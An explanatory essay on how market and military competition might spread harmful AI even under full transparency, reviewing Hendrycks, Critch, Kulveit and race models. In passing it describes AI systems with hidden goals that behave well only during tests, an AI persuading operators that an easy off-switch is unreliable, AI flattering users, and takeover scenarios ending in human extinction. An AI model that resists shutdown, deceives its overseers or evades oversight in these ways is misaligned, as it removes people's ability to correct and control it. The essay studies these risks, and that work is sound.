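# Competitive selection for misaligned AI behaviour under full transparency

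## The claim, and what "full transparency" means

Competitive selection is the process by which rivalry spreads the systems that win customers, funds or battles and removes those that do not, whatever anyone intends. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about it because the qualities that win a market or a war may not serve people. Many versions of this worry depend on ignorance, such as buyers being unable to judge the product or developers being unable to tell what a trained system is pursuing. Another version of the worry is that rivalry can spread an AI system even when nobody misunderstands its objective, and that the system can still harm people or weaken their control over it.

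Japan's return to firearms is a rough precedent. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) cite it in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, where they argue that competitive pressure has so far shaped the future more than anyone's deliberate choices. In the Tokugawa period, Japan largely did away with firearms and kept a samurai-led order for more than 200 years. After 1853 it took up guns again to hold off Western colonisation, against the values of its own elite. The elite presumably understood guns well enough, but adopted them because they would have lost without them.

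Writers use "misaligned" in at least two ways. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses it to describe an AI agent that diverts its owner's resources to a task the owner never authorised. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) measures alignment by how far a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. The claim about selection needs something close to this wider sense: a system is misaligned if it optimises in a way that reduces human welfare or human oversight, whether or not it does what its owner wants. Oversight means people's ability to inspect, correct or stop a system in time to matter. This definition has the drawback of counting perfectly obedient software as misaligned if it runs a polluting factory. Readers who prefer to keep the word for disobedient machines can take the claim to be about obedient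 machines and their side effects, which changes little of its substance.

A hidden goal, by contrast, is one that a system has but its developers have not detected. Training adjusts a system until it scores well, and Clarke and Whittlestone point out that many different objectives can produce the same good score. A system trained to further a company's aims might instead learn to maximise quarterly revenue, and end up colluding with the auditors. In the extreme case, called deceptive alignment, the system behaves well to hide its real goal. Their survey also covers a separate, less explored concern, which is that competitive pressure could leave humanity more powerless without any explicit loss of control to AI systems.

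### Visible to whom?

Full transparency is an idealisation in which everyone concerned can see all objectives, capabilities, conduct and consequences. No real market comes close, but the idealisation helps test whether a harm depends on opacity, because a harm that would persist under full transparency does not. In real cases, people often see some of these things but not others, and who can see them matters as much as which ones are visible.

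- **Objective.** This is what the system optimises: sales, say, or time spent in an app. An objective is known in the full sense when the owner, the rivals and those affected can all state it correctly. That is a lot more than the owner knowing it.
- **Capability.** This is what the system can do, including what it can do badly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that safety may be extremely hard to measure even for people who understand a system's technical details, so the developer itself may be in the dark.
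- **Conduct.** This is what the system does from day to day, and whether a person checks it. A firm can read logs that its customers never see.
- **Consequences.** Buyers can learn about these by tracking failures after release, though Askell and colleagues note that waiting is a poor strategy where a failure could be irreversible. Developers may know sooner. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expects competition to push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. That is one person's forecast, but it describes consequences that insiders can see and the public perhaps cannot.

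In Pinter's model of an economy, each owner hands computing capacity to an AI agent whose objective is the firm's expected profit plus a "proxy score" for apparent achievements, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner knows this objective and anticipates the agent's response, but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity to the proxy until the expected profit lost on the last unit equals the score gained from it. Diversion also raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm, but each investor takes that probability as given because they are too small to affect it.

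Diversion leaves fewer useful AI services, so firms want less labour, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful service earns more at the margin. This draws the agent back to productive work, but only partly, because a more likely common loss reduces the return on useful work and leaves the proxy score unchanged. Pinter holds the agent's objective fixed, so this is not a model of selection. It does show that an agent can impose losses on other people when its owner knows its objective and nobody is deceived.

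### Failures that information cures, and failures that it does not

Economists have long distinguished markets that fail because someone lacks information from markets that fail even when everyone is fully informed. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the standard treatment of the first kind. It is about used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Sellers know the quality of their own car, but buyers know only the average. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer would value it at one and a half times its quality. A sale at the right price would leave both better off. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of *p*/2, so buyers value them at only three quarters of *p*, and no car is sold at any price.

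When buyers and sellers have the same information, trade resumes, with an average gain of half a unit of value per car if buyers have enough income. Akerlof notes that this information can be incomplete as long as both sides share the same estimate of quality, so the damage comes from the difference in what they know.

He also compares lemons to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, and finds the comparison instructive but incomplete. With money, both parties can presumably tell the good from the bad. The bad still drives out the good because a debased coin buys as much as a sound one, so people spend the debased coin and keep the sound one. A worse article can therefore drive out a better one even when everyone can tell them apart, provided that the price does not respond to the difference.

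The same distinction applies to product safety. Askell and colleagues explain that if customers have accurate information and prefer safer products, they will refuse unsafe ones or pay less for them. In a market that works well, with perfect information about expected harm, companies should then invest the socially optimal amount in safety. This can fail when a product harms people who are not customers. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A driver who knows about the brakes might accept the risk in return for a discount, but a pedestrian faces the risk without getting the discount. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone who is not party to the decision or the trade. In AI, the equivalent of the pedestrian might be a defendant whom a court assesses with a biased risk tool that somebody else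 bought.

Rivals also make one another worse off, which drives an arms race. A company that spends less on safety can develop faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues first describe this "race to the bottom" with companies that have full information about one another's investments and chances of winning. They add that companies without full information can still race by acting on their expectations (formal race models vary what the rivals know). The race does depend on some reward for being early, which they concede AI may not offer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the same trade-off between effort spent on preventing dangerous behaviour and the speed at which a developer can scale up capabilities.

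Full information does not fix such failures, but bargaining might. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) describes a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to his herd of two destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays $3 in damages for the third steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to stay at two, which he gives up if he keeps the third. Either way the steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if it brings in more than that. Liability therefore changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

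This result assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that the parties' rights are clear enough for a court to uphold. Coase himself calls costless bargaining very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them they want to deal, negotiate, draw up a contract and inspect whether the other side keeps to it. Full transparency would remove the need for inspections and most of the searching. People would still have to negotiate, even when one factory's smoke affects a whole city, and Coase thinks government regulation is especially likely to do better than private deals in that case. Transparency also would not make anyone keep a promise. Some of those affected, such as the future generations that Askell and colleagues mention, cannot negotiate at all.

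Even perfect bargaining eliminates only the harm that costs its victims more than it earns for those who cause it. When the law gives victims no right to stop the damage, they have to pay to have it stopped. Coase sets aside questions of fairness.

### Two firms and a human supervisor

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight of AI to be at a significant disadvantage to companies that cede control. A small example with invented numbers shows how that pressure works when everyone has full information. Two firms sell the same AI service, and each decides once whether to keep human supervisors, who are slow and cost money. The table gives the profits, with firm A's first.

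| | B keeps supervision | B drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps supervision** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A drops supervision** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both firms drop supervision, people outside the market also suffer harm. Both firms know this, along with every number in the table, what the system optimises and what the other firm is thinking.

If firm B keeps its supervisors, firm A earns 3 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping them. If B drops its supervisors, A earns 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. A earns more by dropping its supervisors in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both firms drop them. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Each firm earns 2 when both could have earned 3, and outsiders suffer harm that the table doesn't include. Publishing more information wouldn't change the outcome, because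 all of it is already public.

If a court fines a firm 3 for dropping supervision and collects the fine, both firms keep their supervisors. Dropping them earns 2 against a rival that keeps its own and minus 1 against a rival that does not, while keeping them still earns 3 and 1 respectively. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect. With a fine between 1 and 2, each firm would want to do the opposite of the other, so one would supervise and the other would not. The firms could also write the penalty into a contract with each other, which is Coase's remedy, provided that somebody enforces the contract.

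Pressure from customers can have the same effect as a court's fine. Suppose customers can see which service has supervisors, and an unsupervised firm therefore earns 3 less from them. The arithmetic is the same as with the fine, and both firms keep their supervisors. Visibility solves the problem here, but only because the people who see the difference also care about it and can act on it by paying less or buying elsewhere. If all the harm falls on outsiders, customers have no selfish reason to ask for the discount.

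*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a user who consults many competing misaligned AIs does nearly as well in equilibrium as she would with one perfectly aligned AI. The main condition is that her interests can be written as a weighted average of theirs. The theorem covers only her interests, so it protects a third party only as far as she cares about that party.

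The example assumes the firms choose only once. If they meet again every year and can see what the other did, each can threaten to drop supervision for good once the other does. Keeping supervision is then worthwhile for a firm that values next year's profit at least two thirds as much as this year's. Visible conduct helps because a firm must see that the other has dropped supervision before it can carry out the threat. Askell and colleagues caution that very rapid AI progress could make the real situation more like a single round.

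If each firm earned 4 instead of 2 when both drop supervision, dropping it would still be the better choice for each, but the firms would be happy with the result and have no reason to sign an agreement to keep supervision. Returning to supervision would reduce their combined profit by 2. Outsiders who stood to lose more than that without supervision could pay the firms to restore it, provided they could organise, raise the money and hold the firms to the deal. Otherwise they would need a rule that somebody else enforces.

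### Three questions for a real case

A claim that a system's objective was known must specify who knew it among the owner, rivals, customers and bystanders. If some of them were wrong about the objective, the system may have spread because of their mistake, so the case is weak evidence for competitive selection under full transparency. The same is true if they misjudged the system's capability, conduct or consequences, which can happen even when everyone knows the objective.

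Harm to rivals or outsiders is stronger evidence than harm to customers, because a well-informed buyer can ignore harm to others when deciding what to pay. Customers who knew the risks and kept buying may simply have thought the product worth it, in which case it is debatable whether the system harmed them at all.

It matters who can switch supplier or bind rivals. In the example, the outcome changed when customers could leave and when a court could collect a fine, while the outsiders could only watch. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why those companies have not raced to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for more of their failures.

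## The informal arguments from evolution and economic rivalry

Much of the worry that rivalry will spread harmful AI rests on two informal arguments, one from evolutionary biology and one from economics. In both, harmful AI spreads without any human or machine planning it. Both arguments are detailed enough that a reader can ask, at each step, who would have to be ignorant of what for that step to hold.

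### Natural selection without biology

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise hold it back. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He expects selfish agents to outcompete any altruistic ones that developers build.

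In these arguments, behaviour is "selfish" if it helps a thing make more of itself, often at the expense of others, even without any selfish intention. A liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant, is selfish in this sense. So is an AI that takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed, even if the AI has no idea what a human is. The word therefore covers systems whether or not they have hidden goals.

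To show that natural selection applies to AI at all, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin.

- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt their systems accordingly.
- **Retention.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before.
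- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt the cheaper or more accurate system and rivals imitate it, as TikTok's competitors copied its short clips.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists car designs, musical genres and legal systems among the things that meet them, and he does not claim that all of these endanger people. He singles out AI agents because they can act on the world, compete with people and perhaps one day manage without them.

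He also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are faithful, the equation reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies that each individual leaves and a bar marks an average. The covariance measures how far *w* and *z* rise and fall together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI agents wait for a person's approval before they act and half do not. Each year firms expand their use of the agents that wait by 10%, and their use of the agents that don't wait by 30%. The covariance is 0.05 and the average of *w* is 1.2, so in one year the share of agents that act without approval rises from 50% to about 54%. After ten years it is about 84%.

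This calculation would hold even if the firms had read a complete description of both kinds of agent. Knowledge affects the result only by changing the growth rates. If firms learned to fear unapproved actions and bought fewer of the agents that take them, those agents' share would fall. So selection can operate under full transparency, but whether it spreads something harmful depends on what well-informed people choose or have to put up with.

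One of Hendrycks's examples shows informed choice working rather well. Microsoft used its monopoly to protect its browser, Internet Explorer, by requiring it for certain websites and preventing users from removing it. But users kept running into errors and security problems. Because they could notice these faults and switch, they left for browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022.

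### Traits that need concealment and traits that do not

The evolutionary argument therefore depends on which traits help an AI system to spread. The table sorts the traits that Hendrycks discusses by whether anyone has to be mistaken for the trait to pay. (The sorting is not his.)

| Trait | Why it might spread | Who must be ignorant, and of what |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces human workers | It is cheaper and faster | Nobody |
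| Acts without a person's approval | It saves time | Nobody |
| Gains money and influence | It achieves more for its owner | Nobody, if the owner wants this |
| Is hard to switch off | Removing it would disrupt the owner's work | Nobody, though the owner may not have foreseen the dependence |
| Tells people what they want to hear | They reward it | The user, of the truth |
| Only appears useful | Customers buy it | The customer, of its capability |
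| Breaks the law without getting caught | It gains more than rivals that obey | Regulators and victims, of its conduct |
| Behaves well only during tests | Developers release it | The developer, of its objective |

Hendrycks tells a story in which supervisors at first check an AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the firm removes the checks to save money. Later it gives the AI open-ended tasks, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals do the same or fall behind. None of this requires anyone to deceive the firm. An AI that behaved well to win the firm's trust would have a hidden goal, but the story works equally well with an AI that was simply good at the job.

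Being hard to switch off is a less clear case. Hendrycks compares an AI that is simple to deactivate with one that is tightly integrated into daily operations, and expects the integrated one to last longer. The operators may understand this and still find removal too expensive. But he also imagines an AI persuading its operators that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable. If that claim were false, the trait would depend on deception.

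The traits in the lower half of the table all depend on somebody being unable to see something. Hendrycks illustrates them with the Volkswagen software that lowered a car's emissions only during official tests. In summarising his argument, he expects people to copy whichever AI systems achieve their goals best, including those that cheat or do damage, as long as nobody catches them. Under full transparency they would be caught, so deception would stop being an advantage wherever somebody wanted to punish it and had the power to do so.

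He also gives a hypothetical example in which leaders knowingly accept the danger. Two countries are at war. The leaders of one estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. If autonomy otherwise saves them from defeat, it is the better choice for anyone who considers loss of control less than ten times as bad as defeat. That threshold would drop to five times as bad if refusal meant only a 50% chance of losing the war.

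Competition can also make AI systems harder to understand, even when buyers can see this happening. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later programs such as AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves, which made them stronger and more general but much harder to understand. Hendrycks argues that developers voluntarily gave up the control that explicit rules gave them as they competed to build the most impressive models. His evidence is a short history without measurements, and customers may have been right to want the better program. Still, it suggests that a fully transparent market might not stay transparent, because buyers may prefer a system even when they know it is opaque.

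### Wild selection or domestication?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to the evolutionary argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*. They grant that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but think it resembles domestication more than selection in the wild. People with foresight decide which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient and unaggressive ones, as breeders did with dogs. Even a fiercely competitive market therefore need not produce the selfish drives found in wild animals.

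Hendrycks had already answered a version of this. He argues that people who appear to be in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive. He counts selecting an AI because it is more competitive as natural selection, and by this standard nearly all industrial AI development already works that way. A developer that selects against selfishness in its own systems may lose to one that doesn't. Such selection may also come too late, once people depend on a system. He compares this to trying to shut down the internet today to rebuild it with better security.

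This reply shows that competition limits the breeder's choice, but not that the limits favour disobedience. A firm that buys an AI agent wants one that does what the firm asks, and so do its rivals. Boudry and Friederich seem more convincing on that point. But obedience protects only the person the system obeys. A guard dog is fully domesticated, and it is dangerous to other people because it obeys its owner. Firms could likewise breed AI systems to cut jobs or act without approval, and those systems would be doing what the firms selected them to do.

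Transparency would help developers get rid of deceptive systems, because they can select only against traits they can see. It would do nothing about traits that developers want but that harm other people. Hendrycks's reply is most convincing for these traits, because a developer that gives up a profitable trait to protect other people may lose customers who don't care about that harm.

Domestication also requires a breeder. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) discuss a related possibility, "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. If people no longer decided which systems got copied, they would need a way to interrupt the copying to control what spread, even if they knew every system's objective.

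### The production web

The economic argument does not need the comparison with biology. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story about an economy that gradually stops needing people. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and competing companies turn it into software for managers. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without any outside company. Software and robots replace most workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

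At first people receive plenty of cheap goods. The companies then switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for their basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies use up or destroy resources such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

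Critch then varies the story, with software taking over engineering before management in one version and the banks automating and keeping up in another, but the ending stays the same. He calls such a process "robust" because it continues after a disturbance, and "agent-agnostic" because it hardly matters who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people can take the lead. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going by removing slow producers, whoever they are, so fixing or closing a single company would not stop it. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the pressure as well as give AI systems better preferences.

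Several steps in the story depend on ignorance. People could loosely describe each company's objective as maximising production, but its true objective is a large, opaque network of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Regulators cannot follow what the companies do, and the public learns the consequences too late. The early steps do not require ignorance, because managers can adopt better software and companies can prefer faster trading partners while understanding exactly what they are doing.

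The version with automated banks comes closest to testing what visibility would change. In it, regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how that spending serves their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. The governments in this race can all see one another's rules and the resulting growth. But the companies' true objectives remain opaque here too, so the reporting falls short of full transparency.

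The ending would be much harder to believe if everyone had known the objectives and their consequences from the start. Countries might well compete for factories that pollute somebody else's river, but they would be less likely to compete for companies they knew would use up the oxygen. A fully transparent version would need another reason why nobody stops the companies in time, such as governments being unable to make a binding agreement.

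Critch tells a shorter story about war that isolates the mistake more clearly. Two countries monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if it detects an attack. In one version, machines retaliate automatically, and in the other, people retaliate under public instructions. In both versions, a detection system malfunctions and everyone dies. The threat is public, as deterrence requires, and the only mistake is about whether an attack has happened.

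### Where would an aligned firm turn on its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he could not see where a firm with aligned AI would act against its shareholders. The firm could automate completely, join the production web and grow as fast as any other. Competition might force it to invest heavily, but would not determine how it used the eventual proceeds, and an aligned chief executive would use them for the shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, the executive would work as hard to secure it as to build factories. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way, pursuing something their owners never wanted.

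Critch answered with an example about board meetings. An automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to strike a deal, and antitrust law may not help.

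The board in this example hears an accurate warning and still chooses to give up some of its oversight, so it no longer sees what the executive does from day to day. Publishing complete logs would not help much if reading them took as long as the meetings. Christiano was not persuaded. He thought that an executive that keeps the board content with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of the misalignment researchers are trying to prevent. He thought an aligned executive would also have told the board where the drift was leading.

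He had also asked why any company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production. Critch answered that the companies are stuck in a bad equilibrium. Another answer comes from models of strategic delegation, in which an owner can gain by giving a manager an objective different from the owner's own and letting rivals see it.

Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about how much looking after people would disadvantage a firm. Christiano thought it would cost so little that the firm would take a very long time to fall far behind its competitors. Suppose investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one investor spends more on human needs and reinvests only 95%. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the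 fall is a little under a third. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could give firms a much larger advantage early on, while AI was transforming the economy.

To explain that advantage, he imagined a culture in which a faction puts efficiency above human values. The faction makes its culture more productive, and a rival culture has to follow. But he specified that the change is too subtle to make the leaders of the two cultures meet and agree to stop it. His defence of the story therefore relies on leaders failing to notice the change when they could have prevented the outcome.

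Carl Shulman pressed this point in the same exchange. He argued that a few governments hold most of the power needed to slow AI development, and that they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest and competent, they would warn the leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, and the leaders would have every reason to make a deal. Critch still estimated a chance of at least 10% that, within this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He made this personal estimate in 2021 and gave no calculation for it.

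Shulman's argument works best for harms that would kill the decision-makers too. Leaders have much less reason to stop a process that makes their own country richer while harming people elsewhere. Christiano's question about shareholders has a similar limit, because a firm can serve its shareholders faithfully while harming people who own no shares.

### Losing influence without a schemer

The companies in the production web end up pursuing objectives that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues examine why economies, states and cultures serve people, and argue that people could lose their influence even without a sudden jump in AI capability or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

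People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on people to keep running. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms need people as workers and as customers. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to look after those citizens. It would have less reason to if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

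Markets and governments already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems might pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. An AI that does this may be doing exactly what its owner wants, and it needs no secret plan or goal of its own.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two further pressures that would speed up the change. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, while few comparable rules or costs apply to AI systems. Firms and individuals also have less reason to invest in human skills that they expect machines to replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for machines.

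People might notice all this and still be unable to stop it, because the changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws help them to replace more workers. Because this is a problem of power, it could continue even if the workers understood every step. But the argument also involves some ignorance, since Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast and complex for people to oversee, and warn that strong economic growth could mask the loss of human influence.

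The worse the outcome, the more the argument depends on people not foreseeing it. In the milder outcome, people stay wealthy through shares or public payments but make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. Well-informed people might accept that, and some would see it as a comfortable retirement. In the worse outcome, AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford the basics. Few would knowingly agree to this while they could still refuse. Under full transparency, the danger is that each step looks acceptable to the people who can stop it, and that those who object have lost their bargaining power by the time they do.

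Christiano's question also applies here. If people own the AI systems and the systems obey them, the profits should go to people, though this is less reassuring for anyone who owns no capital and whose labour nobody needs.

### When competition serves the user

Rivalry can also help people, as in the theorem from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* about a user of several misaligned AIs. In the paper's model, the user must choose an action *a*, and the best choice depends on a state of the world *y* that she cannot observe. Several providers know more about *y* than she does, and each has its own preferences about what she should do. Before she chooses, each provider commits to a rule for how its AI will talk to her.

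The main condition is that the user's preferences lie close to the "convex hull" of the providers' preferences, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Let *u* be the user's utility and *U*ᵢ the utility of provider *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the world

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

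The number *ε* measures how badly the best weighted average fits. The weights have to exist, but nobody has to know them. In one version of the game, the user compares the providers and picks the one that serves her best. In every Nash equilibrium of that game, she gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2*ε*.

The proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose the user's utility is more than 2*ε* below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. Any provider could switch to the rule that such an AI would use, and she would then choose that provider. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, and the outcome is the same whichever one switches, so the switch cannot raise the weighted average of their utilities. That average follows the user's utility to within *ε*, so the switch can raise her utility by at most 2*ε*, which contradicts the assumption.

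A similar guarantee holds when she consults all the providers at once, as long as her response to good advice doesn't depend on who gives it. One sufficient condition is that an aligned AI could tell her enough to identify her best action.

The model assumes that the user can see how each provider's AI behaves before she relies on it. In the model, seeing this behaviour is enough to protect her, even if she does not know what the providers want.

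*Emergent Alignment via Competition* illustrates the condition with a doctor who consults AI systems backed by drug companies. Suppose each of *k* companies cares about the patient as much as the doctor does, but also gains a bonus *b* whenever she prescribes its own drug. If she always prescribes exactly one of their drugs, the average bonus is *b*/*k* whichever one she chooses. Because this average is constant, the companies' biases cancel out and *ε* is zero.

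They do not cancel completely if she can also prescribe nothing. The average bonus is then *b*/*k* for a drug and zero for no drug. The best choice of *c* leaves an error of *b*/2*k*, so the doctor could lose up to *b*/*k*. This loss shrinks as more companies join. But if every company gained *b* from any prescription, she could lose up to *b* however many companies there were. Competition cancels biases in different directions, but not a bias that all the providers share. AI companies that all profit when people use AI more would share such a bias.

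The experiments in the paper test how easily weighted averages can match a user. In one, a language model prompted as an "everyday person" stood in for the user and judged 1,000 moral scenarios. The researchers then reworded the prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect providers. The best weighted average had an error about 52% lower than that of the best single provider. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real people, the reduction was about 71%. These results support the idea that many flawed attempts at alignment can err in different directions, so that a weighted average comes close to the right answer. But rewording a prompt produces fairly haphazard errors, and companies with similar business models may make the same errors.

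The model also includes rivalry but not selection, since the providers' preferences stay fixed and no provider goes bankrupt or copies a more successful one. It therefore cannot show which kinds of provider would survive, which is what worries Hendrycks and Critch.

Since the theorem protects only the user, competition can leave other people worse off. Suppose the doctor's patients want antibiotics for minor infections, and she cares about pleasing them but not about the spread of resistant bacteria. A single provider that cared about resistance might steer her towards prescribing fewer. If the theorem applies, competition will move the advice she gets towards what she wants, and she will prescribe more. She would be better served, but people who later caught a resistant infection would be worse off, even if everyone involved had known the risk.

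## Models in which information is a variable

Readers of the arguments from evolution and economic rivalry must judge for themselves which steps would still hold if people knew more. A formal model can test this by changing what the competitors know and keeping everything else the same. Researchers have modelled two situations this way. One is a race to build a dangerous technology, in which the racers may or may not know how capable they are. The other is selection among AI systems that multiply or die out depending on how accurately people reward the helpful ones.

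### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn uniformly between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

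A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than corner-cutting, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about who knows the capabilities.

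**Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*µ*. Its expected payoff is *s* if it wins and (1 − *e*)*s* if it loses, a difference of *es*, so the higher chance of winning gains it *esδ*/*µ*. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *δ*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

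**Each team knows only its own capability.** Suppose two teams both follow a rule *s* = *kx*, so that more capable teams take more care. The more capable team then wins, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/*µ*. Cutting safety by *δ* lets it overtake rivals who are up to *δ*/(1 − *k*) more capable, which raises its chance of winning by *δ*/((1 − *k*)*µ*). The gain is this increase times *ekx*, and the loss is *δx*/*µ*. They are equal when *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). With *n* teams, the same steps give *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1). The winner's capability averages *nµ*/(*n* + 1), so the risk is 1 − *knµ*/(*n* + 1), provided *µ* is small enough that *kx* never exceeds 1.

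**Everyone knows every capability.** The outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would expect about *s* − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from losing. The second team gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or total safety if the gap is larger than *e*. The risk is the average of 1 − Δ/*e* over all races, counting races with gaps larger than *e* as zero.

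The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams in two examples.

| | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

In the upper row, teams that know nothing choose total safety, because *µ*/(*en*) is exactly 1. With private knowledge, *k* is 1/2 and the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3. With public knowledge, the gap is less than 1 in three quarters of races, and the leader cuts its precautions whenever this happens. The average risk is 5/9 in those races and 5/12 across all races.

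In the lower row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Capabilities vary so little that even the most capable team possible would choose a safety level of only 1/3 if it had to guess how close its rival was. A leader who can see the gap chooses a level above 1/3 in four races out of nine. Ignorance is still the safest condition, which Armstrong and colleagues find is true throughout their model. They call the danger added by knowledge an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from people knowing something true.

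Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or public, but can make it safer when capabilities are private. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22% under public knowledge, since the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. Under private knowledge, the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

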